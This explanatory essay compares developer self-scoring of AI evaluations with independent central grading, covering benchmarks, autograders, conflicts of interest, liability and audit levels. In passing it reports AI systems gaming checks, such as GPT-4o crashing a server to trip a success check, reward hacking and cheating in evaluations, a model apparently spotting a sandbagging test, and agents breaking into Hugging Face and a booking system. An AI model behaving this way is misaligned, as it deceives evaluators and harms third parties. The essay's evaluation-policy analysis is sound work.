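# Who should score AI evaluations: independent graders or the developers themselves

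## What scoring is, and who can do it

An evaluation of an AI system is a test in which someone gives the system a question or a task, watches what it does and applies a rule to decide how well it did. Scoring is the last step, which turns the record (an answer, a log of actions, a finished piece of software) into a verdict or a number. Large developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have teams that test and score their own models. Outside government bodies also score them, including the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the standards agency NIST. Private organisations do too, and *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Irregular and AVERI.

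A developer may delay a release or add safeguards because of an evaluation score. Yet the methods are new. In early 2026, CAISI wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments on a draft guide, that consistent practices were only beginning to emerge.

### One test, stage by stage

CVE-Bench is a collection of hacking tasks for agents, which are language models that can use tools such as a command line and act over many steps. In each task, the agent has to write an attack that exploits a publicly known flaw in a server's software. An automatic check records a success if it detects a specific effect on the server, such as the server no longer responding. CAISI ran a private version of this benchmark and later searched its old logs for problems. In one run, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was supposed to craft a request that would send the server into an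 infinite loop. It instead flooded the server with random data until the server went down, and the check recorded a success.

Whether that run deserves a pass depends on choices people make at every stage of the test, starting with the task. Designers have to decide what they want to know. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from NAAIMES, an international network of government testing bodies, calls this the measurement construct. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, AISI describes starting from a risk model, a map of how an AI system could contribute to a real harm, and choosing tasks that represent steps towards that harm. In the server task, the construct is skill at exploiting a particular flaw. The dead server is only a sign of that skill, but a convenient one because a program can detect it. NAAIMES warns that automation pulls designers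 towards whatever a machine can score, so the loophole may exist before any model has run.

Testers then run the model in a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and prompts and sets its limits. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of "an agent" always tests the model and harness together. Elicitation means getting the model to perform as well as it can by rewriting prompts, allowing more reasoning, adding tools or switching off safeguards that would make it refuse. With too little elicitation, the test understates what the model can do. Testers who tune their prompts on the same items that produce the final score may overstate it, so NAAIMES tells them to use separate items for tuning and scoring.

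The harness produces a transcript, the complete record of what the model wrote and did. Anthropic distinguishes this from the outcome, the state of the world when the run ends. A flight-booking agent may say that it has booked a seat, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. For the crashed server, the outcome is the same whether the agent exploited the flaw or flooded the machine, and only the transcript shows which it did. A scorer also needs that transcript to be complete. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), a system for judging agents from their records, flagged 10 of 11 runs that another benchmark's auditors had ruled to be cheating. It missed the run whose training-data script was missing from the record.

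Then someone scores the run, and the result depends on the rule they use. GPT-4o passes if the rule is "the server stopped responding", but fails if the rule also requires that the named flaw was the cause. A tester concerned about outages from any cause could defend the pass. A scorer might also discard the run because they consider the test defective.

Strict rules can also fail a good answer. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking problem because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected answer. In hacking tests, a scorer cannot forbid all break-ins, because breaking in is the task. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI defines cheating as acting outside a task's stated scope or against its explicit rules, such as by attacking a machine other than the target. The term does not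 imply an intent to deceive. Every model AISI examined attempted to cheat by this definition. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1 percent of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

Successful cheating matters more than attempted cheating, and it is rarer. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman's summary of CAISI's search, reports that at least 4.8 percent of logs on the server tasks contained a solution obtained by cheating, compared with only 0.3 percent on Cybench, another hacking benchmark. These shares are small enough that the choice of rule might seem minor.

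The scoring of cheating greatly changed the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR (2026) tested in June. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Under METR's standard rule, which counts cheating as failure, the estimate was about 11.3 hours. When METR counted the cheating attempts as successes, the estimate passed 270 hours, far outside the range its tasks can measure. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR declined to treat any of the three figures as robust.

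The last stage is the conclusion about capability or risk. AISI's stated goal is for testers to decide in advance which results would cross a threshold for action. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the measurement was not enough to support a conclusion on its own. METR still judged that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-run trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. The outside evaluator's conclusion therefore depended partly on the developer's own scoring.

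### Who or what does the grading

A grader can be a program, a person or another language model. Programs compare an answer with a known one, run tests on code or inspect the state of a machine. They are fast, cheap and consistent, but they mark good work as wrong when it takes an unexpected form. Anthropic mentions coding tasks in which the tests looked for a script at a file path that the instructions had never specified. Whoever writes the check makes all the judgements in advance, so the program makes none during scoring.

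Human experts have the most discretion in scoring. They usually work from a rubric, a set of written rules for assigning scores, but even a careful rubric doesn't cover every case. An expert who read the GPT-4o transcript would probably notice the large amount of random data immediately. But expert time is expensive, and the transcript of one long agent run can fill many pages.

Some evaluations therefore use an autograder, a language model that scores another model's output, normally with a rubric in its prompt. It can handle essays, conversations and long transcripts at scale. But it can also give the same work different scores on different occasions, and both AISI and NAAIMES want testers to check its scores against those of human experts. People still exercise judgement when they write the rubric, choose the grading model and repeatedly adjust the grading prompt. An autograder whose rubric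 covered only the state of the server could pass GPT-4o just as the program did.

Testers often combine the three. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a procedure for catching agents that reach a correct answer without doing the work. Software traces each value in the answer to the output of a command the agent ran, something it read, or text it typed in itself. A model judge rules only on the values whose origin remains unclear. This limits discretion to a small share of the values, although somebody still had to decide that a typed-in answer does not count.

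Three terms describe what can go wrong with a score.

Reliability is the degree to which the same work gets the same score when scored again. In *Open-Endedness Bench*, two scores for the same record differed by a median of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the same autograder gave both, and by 0.08 when different autograders did.

Bias is a consistent lean in one direction, as when a grader decides every doubtful case in favor of one company's models. Averaging over more graders does not remove it if they all lean the same way.

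Validity is how well a score measures what the test's designers wanted to measure. The crashed server is a failure of validity because the pass is not evidence of skill at exploiting the flaw, even though the check would return the same verdict every time and doesn't favour any company.

A single scorer for the whole industry would apply the same rules to every company. But if that scorer's check has a loophole, every company's results will be wrong in the same way.

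### Where scoring happens, and who has a stake in it

People who argue about AI testing tend to treat two questions as one. The first is whether a single body scores everybody's systems by one standard (central scoring) or each developer scores its own, with its own graders and its own reading of the rules (local scoring). The second is whether the scorer gains or loses by the result. The answers can combine in four ways.

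Local scoring by an interested party is the norm. Anthropic says it built tests for its coding product, Claude Code, first for narrow qualities such as concision and later for habits such as over-engineering. The company wrote the tests and sells the product. Hiring outsiders does not by itself change this. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, partly through the data company Scale AI, to rate the outputs of its 2022 InstructGPT models, but it selected the contractors, wrote their instructions and paid them.

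The opposite arrangement is central scoring by a body with no commercial interest in the results. NIST opened such a scheme in 2026. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs them on data it keeps hidden, scores them with the same metrics and publishes every result under the name of the organisation that submitted the model. The tasks so far concern quantum devices, human genome data and images of public emergencies, and are very different from tests for dangerous capabilities.

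A central scorer can also have a stake in the results. MLCommons, a consortium that takes money from member companies, including Google and Microsoft, grades chatbots from several developers on one safety scale called AILuminate. Some of the companies that help pay for the scale also make chatbots. This does not prove that the grades are wrong, but a reader has to check separately whether a scorer is central and whether it is independent.

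The remaining combination, scoring inside one developer by people with no stake in the result, is the hardest to find in a pure form. Embedded assessments, in which outsiders work within the company, aim to provide it. METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol partly did this. Besides running its common tasks, METR used OpenAI's questionnaire answers and reports of internal incidents to assess the company's monitoring. OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information. METR said that OpenAI's review had not led it to change any conclusions, but that the public should not treat the exercise as robust formal oversight.

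That example shows why having no stake is not quite enough. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as independent if the evaluators can use their own judgement on methods and interpretation, and can publish, without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure supplier. The paper separates authority over a test's rules, including its metrics and automated scorers, from control of the models, computing power and money needed to run it. In a joint exercise in 2025, Kenya's AI Safety Institute built tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, while Singapore and the UK led the testing. There is no documented case of Kenya running a model. An evaluator with no stake in the result may still be unable to repeat the test without somebody's permission.

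### The positions

Three views on who should score AI evaluations have serious support. The first is that developers should score their own systems, because they know them best and can test them at every step of development. The second is that independent graders should score everyone by one standard. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) come close to this view in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They object that companies "grading their own homework" has a poor record in other industries, and they want outside auditors who set their own metrics, though they imagine many accredited auditors rather than one central scorer. The third view is that developers should keep doing the scoring, with independent checks added. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, holds this view. According to a Google-supported paper by Hurel and colleagues, the Forum wants third parties to complement internal testing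 by confirming that developers' tests are sound, trying other methods on the same claims, and filling gaps in the developers' capacity.

Much of the dispute between these camps depends on facts that evidence could settle. If competent graders rarely agree on the same transcript, a common standard will deliver less than its supporters expect, though easy agreement may only mean that the graders share a mistake. It also matters how much a stake in the result shifts scores in practice, if at all, and what developers let outsiders see and publish. Because outside graders need assignments and income, the case for independence also depends on who chooses and pays them.

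## The case for developers scoring their own systems

Developers who want to score their own models still give outsiders a role. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes a process that the industry body's member companies run themselves. A company's own team tests whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and, if it has, whether the safeguards work. Outsiders can support either stage but "do not replace" the internal work, because internal teams have "deep knowledge" of their systems. The developer chooses when to bring outsiders in and how deeply to involve them.

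OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) explains what outside evaluators have to get right when they test an agent. OpenAI welcomes outside scores, but it also lists many ways to get a score wrong, and people inside the company are better placed to avoid most of them. The guidance therefore gives good technical support to the developers' case.

### Getting the model's best performance

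OpenAI wants evaluators to decide what they are claiming before they choose a harness. If the claim is that a model can do a certain kind of task, they should use the strongest tools and largest budget that a capable user reasonably would. If the claim is that one model beats another, they should fix the tasks, scoring and budget, and use the same harness or set of harnesses for both. If the claim is that safeguards hold, they should use the strongest attack within the relevant adversary's means, because a weak attack would make the safeguards look more effective than they are and an unrealistically large budget would exaggerate the danger.

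Evaluators who use a comparison setup to measure capability may get a score that is too low. OpenAI calls such under-elicitation "a measurement failure" when it is avoidable. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's simulated hacking environments when the harness used compaction, which keeps relevant information available during longer runs. In AISI's hacking tests, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (fragments of text) improved performance by up to 59 percent, and performance was still rising at 100 million.

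A safety test should find the most that a model can do. This is called elicitation, and it takes detailed knowledge of how the company trained the model. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), good practice is for testers to work closely with the post-training team, which shapes the model's behaviour in the later stages of training. Testers also keep versions of the model that rarely refuse, sometimes with extra training in the dangerous skill. An outsider with only the ordinary version may mistake a refusal for an inability and report that a dangerous model is safe.

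Some elicitation also takes substantial resources. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in areas such as biology and hacking. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company asked outsiders to review this work rather than repeat it, because few organisations other than the major labs have the infrastructure and expertise. The reviewers' advice changed the final procedure.

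One objection is that developers can share much of what they know with outside evaluators. OpenAI gives evaluators advice on elicitation and asks them to run its models at least once in Codex, its coding agent. Outsiders can also be very good at elicitation. AISI's experts used Codex to build a custom harness for GPT-5.5, in which a single attack pattern drew forbidden hacking content from the model across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. A developer that hopes for a low danger score may also not want to use its knowledge fully, and it decides how hard its own testers try.

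Developers can reply that advice is no substitute for a large training cluster. That is convincing for tests like the one on gpt-oss, but much less so for tests that need a good harness and a generous budget. If the argument is right, outsiders should also get lower scores than developers on the same model, which can be checked against published results. In any case, the argument is about who should run the test, and somebody else can score the transcript once the developer has drawn out the model's best performance.

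### Knowing what a run means

OpenAI lists five problems that can distort a score. The score rises when a model exploits a shortcut in the task or the scorer (reward hacking), or when it has seen the answers in training or can look them up during the test (contamination). The score falls when a model refuses a task or deliberately does badly (sandbagging). Broken tasks can raise or lower the score, since a hidden answer file makes a task trivial and a missing file makes it impossible.

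These corrections can be large. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, but human reviewers found that some of the successes were reward hacks, and excluding those lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. Sandbagging is harder to judge. Apollo Research told GPT-5.5 in effect that high scores might block its deployment. The model still answered correctly, but its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected a test in 52 percent of these samples and in none of the comparison samples.

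A transcript alone often doesn't show what caused a result, and the developer has context that can help explain it. The developer can search its training data for a test question, while an outsider without that data can only check whether the model recites details it shouldn't know. The developer can also compare a surprising result with results from earlier versions, or repeat a refused task on a version that rarely refuses.

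The investigation of the Hugging Face incident showed how hard it is for outsiders to examine a developer's systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, then investigated at OpenAI. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had six days on site in total and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. The researchers wrote that these agents had significantly worse judgement than humans. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, added that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

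But OpenAI decided how much time the outsiders had. In November 2026 it agreed to give four outside groups much more access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists model checkpoints (saved versions from different points in training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and talks with the engineers, depending on what each group needs. If a developer can share these things, it is partly responsible for what outsiders don't know. Familiarity with a system can also bias the developer's scoring. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that outsiders who repeat a test may find scoring biases that nobody had recognised, and OpenAI values outside assessments as protection against "self-confirmation".

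The new access still falls well short of what employees have. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the groups seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Her complaint is about OpenAI's terms, but it also supports the developers' premise that, for now, insiders know more.

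Unlike the elicitation argument, this one bears directly on scoring, because deciding whether a success was a reward hack is part of scoring the run. However, it shows that the scorer needs the developer's information, not necessarily its judgment. OpenAI's staff may be the only people who know that a test question was in the training data, but once they disclose it, an outside grader can decide whether the run counts.

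### Scoring while the model trains

Companies make many of their important decisions long before release. The Frontier Model Forum points out that thieves could steal a dangerous model during training, and that a model able to act autonomously could cause trouble even in a controlled setting. Evaluation results that come just before release are too late to prevent either.

Developers therefore watch "leading indicators", which are measurements that are easy to repeat during training. One is perplexity, which measures how well the model predicts the next piece of text in, for example, scientific writing. Another is the score on part of a benchmark. A sudden jump can lead the company to run deeper tests or tighten security. The Forum estimates that automated comparisons with older models take a few days. Tests of the specific skills a novice would need to make a weapon take from a few days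 to a couple of weeks. Kumari also writes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that in-house testers can find a weakness during training and fix it before release.

In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research accepts the premise but concludes that outsiders should work inside the company, with the same access as employees. It argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it would benefit from this arrangement, but the reasoning seems sound. Two of the November agreements already go some way towards it. ITPro reports that METR's work will focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which the model learns from rewards), and that Goodfire, a research lab,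 will analyse models while they train.

A developer can argue that it has too many training runs for a few outside graders to judge every checkpoint, and it is hard to see how anyone else could keep up with routine checks by hand. But an outside body could write a program to do the routine scoring, which the developer could run as often as it likes. That would keep the scorer close to the model, as speed requires, under rules the developer didn't write.

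The practice was also less advanced than the argument implies, at least when the Frontier Model Forum described it in April 2025. Real-time dashboards were not yet established, and methods for inferring a finished model's abilities from earlier snapshots were not yet reliable. A team that adjusts a model while constantly scoring it on the same test risks fitting the model to that test.

### Keeping dangerous results in one place

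When a model does well on a test about biological weapons, the transcript may contain usable instructions, and the methods that produced it can be dangerous too. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), some research on assessing dangerous capabilities is of mutual interest, but methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share. Each extra organisation that holds the transcripts, or a version of the model that rarely refuses, could leak them. The Frontier Model Forum therefore wants outsiders to receive only the minimum information they need, and to prove first that they can protect it. Even Brundage and colleagues, who want outside auditors, agree that many of the details are legitimately confidential.

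For the most sensitive subjects, however, secrecy may be a reason to use an outside scorer. The Frontier Model Forum itself says that third parties may be particularly helpful in classified areas, where a developer may lack the data or expertise. For example, a company cannot reliably grade an answer about weapons if it has no access to the classified facts needed to check it.

Outsiders can also read the transcripts at the developer's site, so that the transcripts never leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that international inspectors watch evaluations alongside the company's researchers. It also gives developers grounds to object, because inspectors need enough access to be sure they are watching a test of the right model, and that access may create security risks. This is a serious reason to limit how many outsiders enter and what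 they can access, but it doesn't mean that an employee must assign the score.

### Who decides what counts as dangerous

Even after running a test perfectly, a developer has to decide whether the result is bad enough to matter. The companies' thresholds for hacking, collected in the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), leave much of that decision to judgment. Amazon asks whether a model gives "material uplift" to a moderately skilled attacker, and Google DeepMind asks whether it gives "sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks. One of Meta's thresholds is more concrete, since a model crosses it by breaking into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish without human help.

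The Forum acknowledges that developers have to judge for themselves what "significant" help means, which makes companies harder to compare. It suggests they try to agree on a definition. Two models with the same hacking ability should get the same capability score, however their developers plan to release them. A developer could argue that risk depends on those plans, which it knows best, and that is a good reason for it to take part in the release decision. Elicitation, speed and security are no reason for Amazon and Google to use different standards.

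### Whether a company wants the true score

A company that will have to pay for an accident has its own reason to find out how dangerous its model is. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) argues that liability gives companies a direct financial incentive to identify risks and test for them before release. On this view, a developer that fudges its scores mostly misleads itself about those risks.

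A simple calculation shows when this works. Suppose an accurate test would reveal that a model is dangerous. If the company releases it anyway, there is a probability p of an accident that causes damage D. The company has assets A, and the probability that a court makes it pay is q. Let B be the profit from releasing now instead of delaying to fix the problem. Fear of liability will hold the model back only if

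p × q × min(D, A) > B.

The minimum is there because a company cannot pay more than it has. If the inequality fails, the company will release the model whatever the test result, so an accurate bad score does not help it decide whether to release. Lost customers or fines would add to the left side.

In a hypothetical case, a company has $100 billion in assets, delaying a release would cost it $2 billion, and releasing carries a 1 percent chance of an accident that does $1 trillion of damage. If the company has a one-half chance of having to pay for an accident, its expected liability is $0.5 billion. That is less than the cost of delay, so it releases, even though the expected damage to everyone else is $10 billion.

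Economists call a company in this position judgment-proof. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies the idea to frontier AI and cites strong evidence of the effect from environmental liability. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* adds the extreme case, a catastrophe that leaves no working court to award damages. So the motive is weakest for the worst accidents, the kind that dangerous-capability tests address. It should work better for smaller, more frequent harms, such as the case Axios reports of an agent that allegedly hacked a fitness studio's booking system to get its user into a full class. Compulsory insurance could strengthen the motive, because the company would pay for the risk through its premiums before any accident.

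It is also uncertain whether companies would have to pay for harm. Ryan Calo, a law professor, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability, under which a company pays however careful it was. Victims would have to prove negligence. He still expects negligence law to push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security. But AI companies have resisted stronger rules. According to The Argument's *We need to be able to sue AI companies*, the industry fought hard against a liability clause in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed.

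Fault-based liability can give a company a reason not to investigate its models' risks. *The 6D effect* describes how a lawsuit can turn internal emails into evidence that a company knew about a risk. A low safety score in the company's files is useful to its engineers, but opposing lawyers can use it too. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) says that model makers might not ask what their models do if liability depends on recklessness or worse.

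*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) offers some support for developers scoring their own systems. In its economic model, a firm can pay to learn how risky its product is. Firms learn more when they may withhold bad results, because a duty to publish makes the information less valuable to them. This holds with no liability and under negligence, and it can make voluntary disclosure better for society. Under strict liability the two disclosure rules have the same effect, because the firm compensates customers for any harm and they no longer need to know the risk. Forcing developers to publish every internal score might therefore lead them to test less. But the firms in this model publish good results and hide bad ones. If developers did the same, the public would see a flattering selection of scores even if they scored their systems honestly.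 The model also covers only harm to customers, who can refuse to buy, whereas an AI accident may hurt people who never used the product.

Developers also answer doubts about their motives by separating roles within the company. The Frontier Model Forum reports that most have assessment teams separate from the teams that build the models, and some also separate the testers from the executives who decide on release. Some write down their scoring criteria before a test so that nobody can adjust them afterwards. These are useful protections against pressure from a particular project, although everyone involved still works for the company. The Forum also warns that fixing the criteria in advance may sometimes be undesirable, because testers often discover flaws in an experiment only once it is under way. That is true, but leaving them open lets the company change the scoring after it has seen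 the results.

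## The case for independent central scoring

Supporters of independent scoring accept that the developer knows most about its model, but they want someone else to give the verdict. They disagree about how centralized the scoring should be. Brundage and colleagues want many private auditors, commercial and non-profit, who apply common criteria under a public overseer. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, propose licensed bodies, each approved for particular kinds of work. Without backing a particular bill, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recommend a policy of "trust but verify", in which the state draws on developers' expertise and has outsiders check their claims.

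None of the main supporters of central scoring proposes that a single body score everything. Kalkar and colleagues also accept that a developer's own tests are sometimes enough. For example, a company might use the same model to draft emails and to screen job applicants, and perhaps only the screening needs an outside evaluation.

Brundage and colleagues define an audit as work by outsiders with deep, secure access to non-public information. The auditors verify a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Verifying means checking whether a specific claim, such as how much computing power a training run used, is true. Evaluating means measuring or analysing the properties of a system or company, which includes scoring. An auditor would also examine how the company makes decisions and protects its models from theft.

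### A stake in the verdict

Developers earn money by releasing models, and a bad score can delay a release. Scoring also leaves room for judgement, as METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. If people's judgement tends to drift towards the result that pays them, developers should not score their own models.

The drift can happen without dishonesty. Kalkar and colleagues point out that forensic science had to develop safeguards because even well-meaning experts can be biased in what they notice and which evidence they pursue. Brundage and colleagues add that safety teams can be pressured to test less or approve a model early to meet a launch date. Close-knit teams may also keep their doubts to themselves. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* that outsiders can bring different methods as well as different incentives.

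Much of the evidence comes from other industries, and not all of it fits. Bommasani and colleagues describe how tobacco companies confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful while publicly stressing uncertainty. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming fairly accurately, but the company called such projections speculative. In both cases the insiders got the science right and the companies misled the public about it, which is a good reason to have outsiders check and publish results but weaker evidence that insiders score badly. Bommasani and colleagues also say they don't assume AI companies have the same motives as oil and tobacco firms. The Boeing 737 MAX disasters are more relevant, because Brundage and colleagues attribute them partly to excessive self-certification under commercial pressure.

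### One rule for every system

Suppose two models each complete 60 of 100 hacking tasks properly and another 10 by cheating. If one developer counts the cheated tasks and the other doesn't, they will publish scores of 70 and 60, and one model will look more capable. Any single rule would give both models the same score, so for comparing systems, having a common rule matters more than having a perfect one.

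Brundage and colleagues argue that the market needs such comparisons. A careful developer pays for safety work, while a careless rival can make similar claims for less. If customers can't tell the two apart, the careful company has higher costs and gets nothing for them, a problem economists call adverse selection. Auditors who work with several companies could also notice a weakness they all share and pass on a fix that one of them has found.

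The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Bommasani and colleagues use as evidence, is a small working example of central scoring. It scored 14 developers on one scale for how much they disclose. They averaged 47 percent for disclosing risks and 31 percent for disclosing what they do to reduce them. A reader could hardly have found that industry-wide gap in the companies' separate reports. But the index scores disclosure, which is much easier to score than dangerous behaviour.

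Developers could all adopt the same rubric and apply it themselves, so a shared rule does not require a shared grader. To justify an outside grader, supporters also have to show that companies would interpret doubtful cases differently. Their main reason for expecting this is that each company has a stake in the result, so the comparability argument depends partly on the argument about conflicts of interest.

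Supporters also disagree about what to compare. Kalkar and colleagues would tie each finding to a particular version, use and group of users, and object to extending it to a whole model family or brand. Brundage and colleagues want conclusions about the whole company, because an auditor who checks only the flagship product may miss a riskier model that staff use internally. Neither group would be satisfied with a ranking of models by a single score.

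### Keeping the answers out of training

A developer that scores its own model has the answer key, which increases the risk of contamination. The answers could get into the training data by accident, or engineers could adjust the model to questions they have seen. An outside grader can keep the key private and return only a score.

Independent central scoring protects the answers better than the questions. The model usually runs on the developer's computers, so the grader has to send the questions there. A developer that records them could work out the answers and train on those. Brundage and colleagues therefore want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent. Auditors could also plant distinctive "canary" data in their tests to help them later detect whether a model was trained on the material.

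A technical solution is to run the test in a sealed computing environment where neither side can see the other's secrets. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AISI, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Until it works for the largest models, keeping the questions secret depends partly on the developer keeping its promise. Even so, using an outside grader improves on the usual arrangement of developers writing their own tests, because a developer would have to break an agreement to get the questions.

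### A score that could have been bad

A good score tells a reader something only if a dangerous model would probably have received a bad one. This can be put in numbers. Suppose a reader is 80 percent confident that a model is safe, and an outside grader passes 95 percent of safe models and 10 percent of unsafe ones. After a pass, the reader's confidence should be

0.8 × 0.95 / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10) ≈ 97 percent.

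Now suppose the reader thinks that a developer scoring itself would announce a pass for 95 percent of safe models and 80 percent of unsafe ones. The same calculation gives only 83 percent, so the announcement hardly changes the reader's mind.

The case for independent scoring holds even if every developer is honest. Outsiders can't distinguish an honest company's self-reported pass from a dishonest company's, so an honest company can benefit from a grader that could fail it. Brundage and colleagues expect companies that pass rigorous audits to have an advantage with governments and other cautious customers.

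The grader must also be able to report that it could not reach a conclusion. Otherwise a company could avoid failing by withholding evidence. Kalkar and colleagues want "insufficient evidence" to be a valid finding, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assume the worst when a company refuses access without a good reason.

The public seems to like the idea of independent scoring. Kalkar and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 67 percent of Americans had a positive impression of independent verification organisations. But the survey came from Fathom, one of the sources they use to describe these organisations, and it didn't measure how accurate independent scoring is.

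### How much evidence an audit needs

A grader can be independent and still not have seen enough. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much an auditor checked and how much it took on trust.

| Level | Length | Evidence required | What the auditor can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the model, with safety filters on and off; the model's written reasoning; the auditor's own private tests; some internal documents and interviews | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment |
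| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the model's internals; samples of training and testing logs; records of decisions and incidents; interviews across the company; repeats of some internal evaluations | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; authority to examine any system or decision; continuous monitoring; detailed records of computing use | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring equipment |
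| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; short-notice inspections; several audit teams that share no dependencies | Entirely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026, "Frontier AI Auditing" described only AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as achievable immediately. It expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year and said the two highest levels might be possible in 2027 with heavy investment. It recommends AAL-1 for frontier developers in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. It very roughly estimates the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels.

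AAL-1 offers less protection than the word "independent" suggests because, although the auditor scores its own tests, it takes the company's statements largely at face value. At AAL-2, the auditor confirms that the model it tested is the one the public uses, and it repeats some of the company's evaluations, which can expose a company that reported only its favourable results. The conflict-of-interest argument therefore supports AAL-2 more strongly than AAL-1, the level available when the paper was written.

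### Mistakes that reach every score

If one body scores every company, it may not notice when a faulty rule or answer key distorts all the results, because it has no other scores to compare with its own.

Having several graders would largely fix this, but only if more than one scored the same system. If each grader took a different company, a mistake would affect fewer scores, but there would still be no second score to reveal it. The graders' mistakes would also have to be unrelated. Suppose each grader has a 10 percent chance of missing a certain flaw. If their errors are unrelated, three graders would all miss it only 0.1 percent of the time. But if half of each grader's misses come from a blind spot they all share, they would all miss it at least 5 percent of the time, however many graders there are.

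Shared blind spots are a realistic worry. Kalkar and colleagues report that the pool of qualified evaluators is small, overlaps heavily with the staff of AI companies and risks becoming an intellectual "monoculture". They want a separate panel of evaluators to review disputed findings. They also propose random checks on evaluators' work, which are probably more useful here because a company is unlikely to dispute a mistake in its favour.

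Using several graders also makes scores harder to compare, especially when auditors make full use of the freedom over metrics that Brundage and colleagues want them to have. One compromise would be a core set of tests that all graders score by the same rules, with each grader free to add its own.

### Whose risks the standard covers

A central standard can also become fixed on the risks its writers care about. Kalkar and colleagues think this is already happening. They complain that American proposals for independent verification focus on catastrophes and neglect more common problems, such as unreliable systems, poor accessibility and harm to people's work.

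Brundage and colleagues use a broader scope that includes emotional dependence on chatbots and help with self-harm. They compared their categories with 300 recent entries in the AI Incident Database and found that the categories covered every incident that involved both frontier AI and very significant harm. But the less serious harms they left out are among those that worry Kalkar's group. A standard can also go out of date, because standards bodies often take years to revise their rules while AI changes within months. Brundage and colleagues would keep the goals stable and let the test methods change.

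More graders would not solve this if they all applied the same standard, since they would leave out the same risks. Graders from different fields with the authority to add tests would help. Kalkar and colleagues instead rely mainly on separating the roles, so that lawmakers decide which risks need evaluation, standards bodies write the criteria and evaluators only apply them. That makes the choice of risks more accountable, although lawmakers can have narrow priorities too.

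### Training towards the grader

Once developers know who will grade them and how, they can train models to please that grader, even without seeing the questions. A developer that submits ten versions of a model and releases the one with the best score has already fitted its choice to the test. Brundage and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the principle that people given a target will work towards the measure and neglect what it was supposed to track.

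Proposed remedies include private tests and open-ended attacks by experts, who look for unexpected failures as security testers do. A grader could also limit how often a company may submit a model. Using several graders would solve part of the problem, because a model fitted to one grader's habits may do badly with another, especially if the company doesn't know in advance who will score it. Adding graders would help much less if they all used similar tests.

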